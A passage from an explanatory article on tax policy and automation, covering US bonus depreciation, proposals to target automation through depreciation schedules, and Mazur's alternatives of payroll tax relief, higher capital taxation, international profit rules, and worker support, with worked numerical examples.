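### US depreciation law after 2025

The United States has gone in the opposite direction. Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002, letting companies deduct 30 percent of the cost of most equipment immediately, and later raised this to 50 percent. The 2017 tax law raised it to 100 percent for 2018 through 2022. The percentage then began to fall, and the provision was due to expire after 2026, according to Frazier & Deeter's *IRS Issues Guidance on Permanent 100% Depreciation*.

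The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made the 100 percent deduction permanent for eligible property that companies acquire after January 19, 2025 (IRS, 2026). It also added a temporary 100 percent deduction for certain production property, according to JD Supra's *What Businesses Should Know About the New 100% Bonus Depreciation Rules*. The tax on equipment today is therefore probably closer to the 5 percent that Acemoglu and his co-authors estimated for the years after 2017 than to the 10 percent in their main calculations.

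Acemoglu would reduce bonus depreciation. In an interview for Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), he argued that this would leave decisions about automation to companies while removing "artificial incentives" to adopt machines that are barely worth having. It is unclear whether this would increase employment. Researchers writing in The Hill found that faster deductions led companies to buy more machinery but had only small effects on job creation. Another study, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, found that employment rose by about 2 percent in counties that benefited more from bonus depreciation, compared with counties that benefited less, but wages didn't change.

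If that is right, ending the deduction could cost jobs. New machines sometimes replace workers, but they can also let a company expand and hire. ITIF's *New Report Warns Against Taxing Robots* (2019) also argues for keeping the incentives because investment in machinery benefits people other than the company that pays for it. The case for repeal is stronger if the government uses the revenue to lower taxes on labor. In Acemoglu and his co-authors' model, the 4 percent rise in employment comes from changing both taxes together.

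### Can a government target only automation?

Vincent Ooi and Glendon Goh (2019) would keep the deductions for most equipment and reduce them only where automation threatens a large group of workers. In *Taxation of automation and artificial intelligence as a tool of labour policy*, they make the Pigouvian argument that a company should bear part of the cost of supporting and retraining the workers it displaces. They would charge the company by changing the schedules for accelerated and bonus depreciation. Tax authorities already run these schedules, so the government wouldn't have to build a new tax from scratch.

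Ooi and Goh give the example of self-driving trucks. Bank tellers could move to other customer service work when cash machines arrived, but a truck driver's main skill is driving, and the trucks would do all of it. Slower tax deductions would delay adoption and give drivers more time to retrain. Ooi and Goh would slow deductions only in a few cases, where unemployment is widespread, irreversible and clearly due to automation.

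Slower deductions might not delay adoption by much. At a 21 percent tax rate and an 8 percent discount rate, a company that had to deduct the $100,000 machine over ten years instead of expensing it would lose about $6,900. That could matter if the machine were only slightly cheaper than a worker, but a machine that saves a $50,000 salary every year would make up the loss within a couple of months. Even with no deduction, the company would lose only $21,000.

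Cutting tax breaks only for automation also brings back part of the problem of defining a robot. South Korea had less trouble because its credit already applied to a list of eligible goods, and the government only had to lower the rate. American bonus depreciation covers most equipment, so Congress could repeal all of it without defining a robot. To repeal it for automation alone, Congress would need a new list, and companies would have a reason to keep their machines off it. A trucking company might buy ordinary trucks and add the self-driving equipment later.

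Deciding which machines belong on the list is even harder. Acemoglu and his co-authors would discourage machines such as self-checkout kiosks, which they think displace cashiers without making stores much more productive. Brown reports in *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'* that the economists acknowledged how hard it is to tell these machines from ones that raise productivity and create jobs.

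Changing depreciation rules would also have little effect on AI that companies rent. An insurer that pays a monthly fee for a claims program has no machine to depreciate, and it deducts the fee as an ordinary business cost. Slower depreciation would affect the program only by making the servers it runs on more expensive, which would also raise the cost of everything else they run.

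## What does Mazur propose instead of a robot tax?

Mazur wants the government to tax wages less, tax income from capital more, and do more for people who lose their jobs. She told Tax Notes that the right mix depends partly on how a country weighs growth against equality.

### Cutting the payroll tax

Mazur described three ways to lighten the payroll tax. The most extreme is to repeal it and replace it with a tax that depends less on wages. Hiring would cost employers less, and workers would keep more of their pay. The government would also have less need to separate labor income from capital income, which is hard when, for example, a consultant can take her own company's earnings as salary or profit. But Mazur called repeal politically infeasible and said it wouldn't solve inequality or labor market disruption.

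Her second option is to exempt employers from their half of the tax. The third is to give workers relief through either a zero-rate bracket or a refundable wage credit. The bracket would exempt a certain amount of each person's wages, while the government would pay the credit even to people who owe no income tax. She compared the credit to the relief American workers had in 2010 and 2011.

The options have quite different effects on a worker who earns $50,000, at least until wages adjust:

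| Option | Employer saves | Worker saves | Government loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repeal | $3,825 | $3,825 | $7,650 |
| Exempting the employer | $3,825 | nothing | $3,825 |
| Exempting the first $10,000 from the worker's half | nothing | $765 | $765 |

Only repeal and the employer exemption make the worker cheaper to employ. Without the employer's half of the tax, the worker would cost less than a $52,000 machine. But if Hemel is right that workers usually bear both halves through lower pay, wages would gradually rise until the worker cost about as much as before. The worker would be better off, but the company would still buy the machine.

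The zero-rate bracket is better suited to helping people whose wages are falling. The $765 saving is 2.55 percent of pay for someone earning $30,000 and 0.51 percent for someone earning $150,000. But the bracket does little for people with hardly any work. Someone who earns $6,000 a year saves $459, and someone with no wages saves nothing.

Exempting wages could also affect pensions because, as Hemel notes, paying Social Security tax on more earnings brings higher benefits, up to a point. Congress would have to decide whether the exempt $10,000 still counted toward those benefits. With a wage credit, it could leave the payroll tax and pension records unchanged and pay workers out of general revenue.

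Mazur admits that every option loses money that Social Security and Medicare need. For every 100 million workers who earn at least $10,000, the zero-rate bracket would cost $76.5 billion a year. Repeal would cost far more. But she argues that the government will need a new source of revenue even if it leaves the payroll tax alone, because automation will shrink taxable wages. Two-thirds of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a RAND research brief.

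Hemel points out that Congress could transfer money from the general budget to the Social Security and Medicare funds. That would keep the programs going, but Congress would still need a source for the money.

### Taxing capital income more

Hemel cites pages 305 to 313 of Mazur's article for reforms that would expand the payroll tax base and raise taxes on capital income. Expanding the base is compatible with the payroll tax relief she described in the interview, because more kinds of income would help pay for Social Security and Medicare. If investors contributed more, workers could contribute less without any cut to the programs. Hung, summarizing the 2018 draft, likewise writes that the reform should reduce the burden on labor income and increase it on capital income.

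A small version of this already exists in the 3.8 percent surtax on investment income. The draft supported keeping it as long as the payroll tax remains, because it covers all capital income instead of singling out income from robots. Its weakness is that it applies only above an income threshold, set at $250,000 for a married couple. A couple living on $240,000 of dividends owes no surtax, while a cleaner who earns $25,000 pays about $1,900 in payroll tax because that tax applies from the first dollar earned.

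Removing the threshold would widen the base, but it wouldn't pay for much payroll relief. In 2016, individual taxpayers reported roughly $100 billion in taxable interest, $250 billion in dividends and $630 billion in net capital gains, according to figures Hemel cites. A 3.8 percent tax on all of that income would have raised about $37 billion, including what the surtax already collected. That is less than half the cost of the zero-rate bracket for 100 million workers.

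The draft went further and called on Congress to eliminate the major tax preferences for capital income. One of the largest is the lower rate on long-term capital gains and most dividends. At the top rates Hemel gives, an investor pays $20,000 in income tax on a $100,000 gain, compared with $37,000 on the same amount of interest or salary. Taxing the gain like salary would raise another $17,000 if the investor still sold the asset.

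*Reimagining the Estate Tax in the Automation Era*, an article in the UC Irvine Law Review, gives reasons for caution about heavier capital gains taxes, including the risks that investors would not sell their assets and that capital would move to countries with lower taxes. A higher rate would give investors more reason to hold their assets until death, so Congress would probably need to end their heirs' exemption from tax on those gains at the same time.

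A more basic objection is that taxing capital may hurt the workers it is supposed to help. Korinek (2020), in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*, explains a well-known economic theorem that the best long-run tax on capital is zero, even for a government that cares mostly about inequality. People use machines to make what they consume, so a tax that leaves the economy with fewer machines eventually leaves everyone with less.

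Suppose investors want to earn 5 percent a year after tax. With a 20 percent tax on the return, they will buy any machine that earns at least 6.25 percent. With a 37 percent tax, the machine has to earn about 7.9 percent, so they no longer buy one that earns 7 percent. If that machine would have made workers more productive, their wages end up lower than they would have been. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, likewise argues that owners shift capital taxes to workers by investing less.

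How much this matters depends on how far investment falls. Korinek says the theorem's assumptions never fully hold in practice, and Acemoglu and his co-authors, who assume that investment responds modestly, calculate a best tax rate on capital of 27 percent. Korinek also argues that AI could make taxing labor inefficient for a similar reason. Workers need enough income to live, much as machines need maintenance, and if AI pushed wages down to that level, a tax on them would reduce the number of people able to work. He would look for other things to tax, such as land, which doesn't disappear when taxed. Mazur's parity between capital and labor doesn't distinguish the return on land from the return on a new machine.

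Mazur thinks a comprehensive tax is less likely than a robot tax to hold back innovation because it doesn't target one factor of production. This is true when a company is choosing between a robot and a conveyor belt, since both bear the same tax. But both also become more expensive to finance, so her warning that a robot tax would discourage investment applies to her own proposal too. The risk that companies will move abroad depends on whom the government taxes. An American shareholder owes US tax on gains whether the company builds its factory in Texas or Vietnam, while a higher US corporate tax gives the company a reason to choose Vietnam.

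The Tax Policy Center's article on projections of how AI might affect the federal debt offers new support for taxing capital. In these projections, debt is lowest when AI replaces workers and the savings go to people at the top, which counts against the claim that automation will drain the budget. But even then, the government collects only a fraction of the new capital income because it taxes that income lightly. In the most optimistic scenario, debt still reaches about 126 percent of GDP by 2056, up from 101 percent now.

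Several economists would replace the lost labor tax revenue by taxing consumption. Bloomberg Government reports that Holtz-Eakin and Lockwood favor this, and Lockwood said it could raise a lot of revenue if wages collapsed while consumer spending stayed high. A consumption tax would avoid the investment problem but could undo Mazur's relief for low earners. Someone who earned $30,000 and spent $27,000 would pay $810 under a 3 percent tax, slightly more than the $765 saved through the zero-rate bracket.

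### Taxing profits across borders

Under traditional rules, a country generally taxes a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or factory. An AI company can sell a claims program to insurers in Brazil without having an office or factory there. Mazur told Tax Notes that countries should stop relying on physical location and agree on new rules for which countries may tax a company and how much of its profit each may tax.

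She supported the two-pillar plan, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Pillar One covers the largest and most profitable multinationals. It would let their customers' countries tax a quarter of any profit above 10 percent of revenue. If the AI company had $40 billion in revenue and $12 billion in profit, $8 billion of the profit would be above that threshold, and its customers' countries would share the right to tax $2 billion. Brazil, with 5 percent of the sales, could tax $100 million.

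Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals. If a subsidiary earns $100 million from software in a country that charges 5 percent, another country can collect roughly the missing $10 million, so the company saves much less by moving the software there. Mazur liked that the plan covers profits from all digital services, whether or not they come from robots, and expected it to reduce profit shifting and tax competition. She acknowledged that countries had a long way to go in carrying it out.

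The plan has since fared badly in the United States, the country that matters most for AI. Pillar One needs a treaty that hasn't taken effect. Many countries, including EU members, Britain and Japan, have adopted the minimum tax, but the United States rejected the deal in January 2025. A year later, the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules that let a country top up their tax on profits earned elsewhere. Those companies still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders.

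International agreement has therefore turned out to be a problem for Mazur's alternative as well as for robot taxes. Her approach has the advantage that companies already calculate their profits, whereas there is no agreed way to calculate a robot's. But a tax on profits collects nothing from companies that don't make any. Ramzanali wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax for this reason. Neither raising the rate nor giving Brazil a share of their profits would change that.

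Profitable technology companies are a better target. Ramzanali cites figures showing that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4 percent. The $75 billion is almost as much as the zero-rate bracket would cost for 100 million workers. But Congress couldn't count on collecting that much every year, because some tax breaks, such as bonus depreciation, mainly postpone tax.

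### Training, benefits and basic income

Mazur wants to help workers move into jobs where people are still needed rather than keep them in jobs that robots do better. She suggests larger education grants, cheaper student loans with higher limits, and tax incentives for employers that hire and train people. The government could also invest in technology that matches displaced workers with vacancies.

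Grants and loans distribute the risk of retraining differently. If a displaced truck driver trains as a medical coder and AI then takes over medical coding, the government loses the money it spent on a grant, whereas a driver who borrowed still has to repay the loan. Higher loan limits are therefore a poor substitute for grants when no one knows which jobs will last.

For people who can't find equally good work, Mazur proposed higher unemployment benefits, minimum wage laws, wage insurance, on-the-job training, and public investment in infrastructure. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. If it covered half the gap, a clerk whose salary fell from $50,000 to $38,000 would receive $6,000 a year. Mazur said wage insurance would encourage employment because people receive it only if they take a job.

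A higher minimum wage fits less well with her concern about over-automation. Raising a full-time worker's pay from $15 to $17 an hour costs the employer about $4,300 a year, including payroll tax. Exempting the employer from payroll tax on the original wage would save about $2,300, so if Congress did both, the worker would still become more expensive relative to a machine.

Mazur was more cautious about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work or wealth. She called it controversial and said the biggest argument against it was that it is extremely expensive. A payment of $1,000 a month costs $1.2 trillion a year for every 100 million people who receive it. Paying the same amount to five million displaced workers would cost $60 billion a year.

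Her other proposals don't require officials to prove that a robot caused someone's job loss. A laid-off cashier needs the same help whether the store installed kiosks or lost its customers. Hemel, who rejects much of Mazur's tax argument, also thinks society owes people a basic safety net whatever the cause. But the political record is discouraging. Korinek wrote in 2020 that unskilled American workers earned less after inflation than they had 40 years earlier, and that over those decades the tax system had become less progressive and support programs less generous.

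According to Hung, the 2018 draft also included measures to encourage innovation directly, such as more funding for basic research, prizes for specific inventions, and financial incentives for small businesses that create jobs.

### Similar proposals in 2026

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September 2026 that would fund help much like what Mazur proposes. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the bill would pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits with new taxes on AI and digital advertising. Only the largest technology companies would pay these taxes.

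Mazur would presumably object to this funding because it singles out one industry. A social media company could owe the advertising tax without replacing any workers, while a bank that automated its back office would owe nothing unless it also sold AI or advertising. But a tax on particular companies is easier to collect than a tax on every robot, and may be easier to pass than higher taxes on all investors.

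Kelly has also discussed other ways for AI companies to contribute, according to Bloomberg Government, but he wouldn't say what they were. The same article reports that Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a tax law professor, suggested that AI companies pay the government in stock instead of cash. This would let the public share in the growth of companies that don't yet make a profit.

Ramzanali lists Mazur's principle as option 27 of 34 AI taxes, under the name "Labor-capital tax parity." He groups it with robot and layoff taxes, which employers would pay. He lists higher capital gains taxes separately, among general reforms that also fall on investors and heirs. Mazur wants both kinds of change, because equalizing what an employer pays for a worker and a machine still leaves the machine's owner paying a lower rate on gains.

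The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group, describes an option similar to Mazur's in *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026). It would strengthen taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations so that more people share in the gains from AI. Korinek and Lockwood also expect the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labor.

Supporters of parity may disagree about whether the country already has it. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) uses estimates by Acemoglu and his co-authors to argue that the overall tax on labor is still far higher than the tax on equipment and software. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, replies that expensing already puts equipment on a par with wages. A law that only equalized deductions might change very little, while one that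 equalized overall tax rates would require a large tax increase on capital, a large tax cut for labor, or some of each.

Two other researchers, Choi and Connell, would first equalize taxes on capital and labor. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026), the government would then tax automation when real wages fell and subsidize it when they rose. In their model, a fixed AI tax designed for a world where AI replaces workers does serious harm if AI instead makes workers more valuable, and vice versa. Their rule limits the harm from a wrong prediction because the tax changes with wages.

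Mazur shares their uncertainty about what AI will do to jobs, and their first step is her main proposal. But their second step would bring back a tax on automation whenever real wages fell, even if a burst of inflation caused the fall, and officials would again have to decide what counts as automation.
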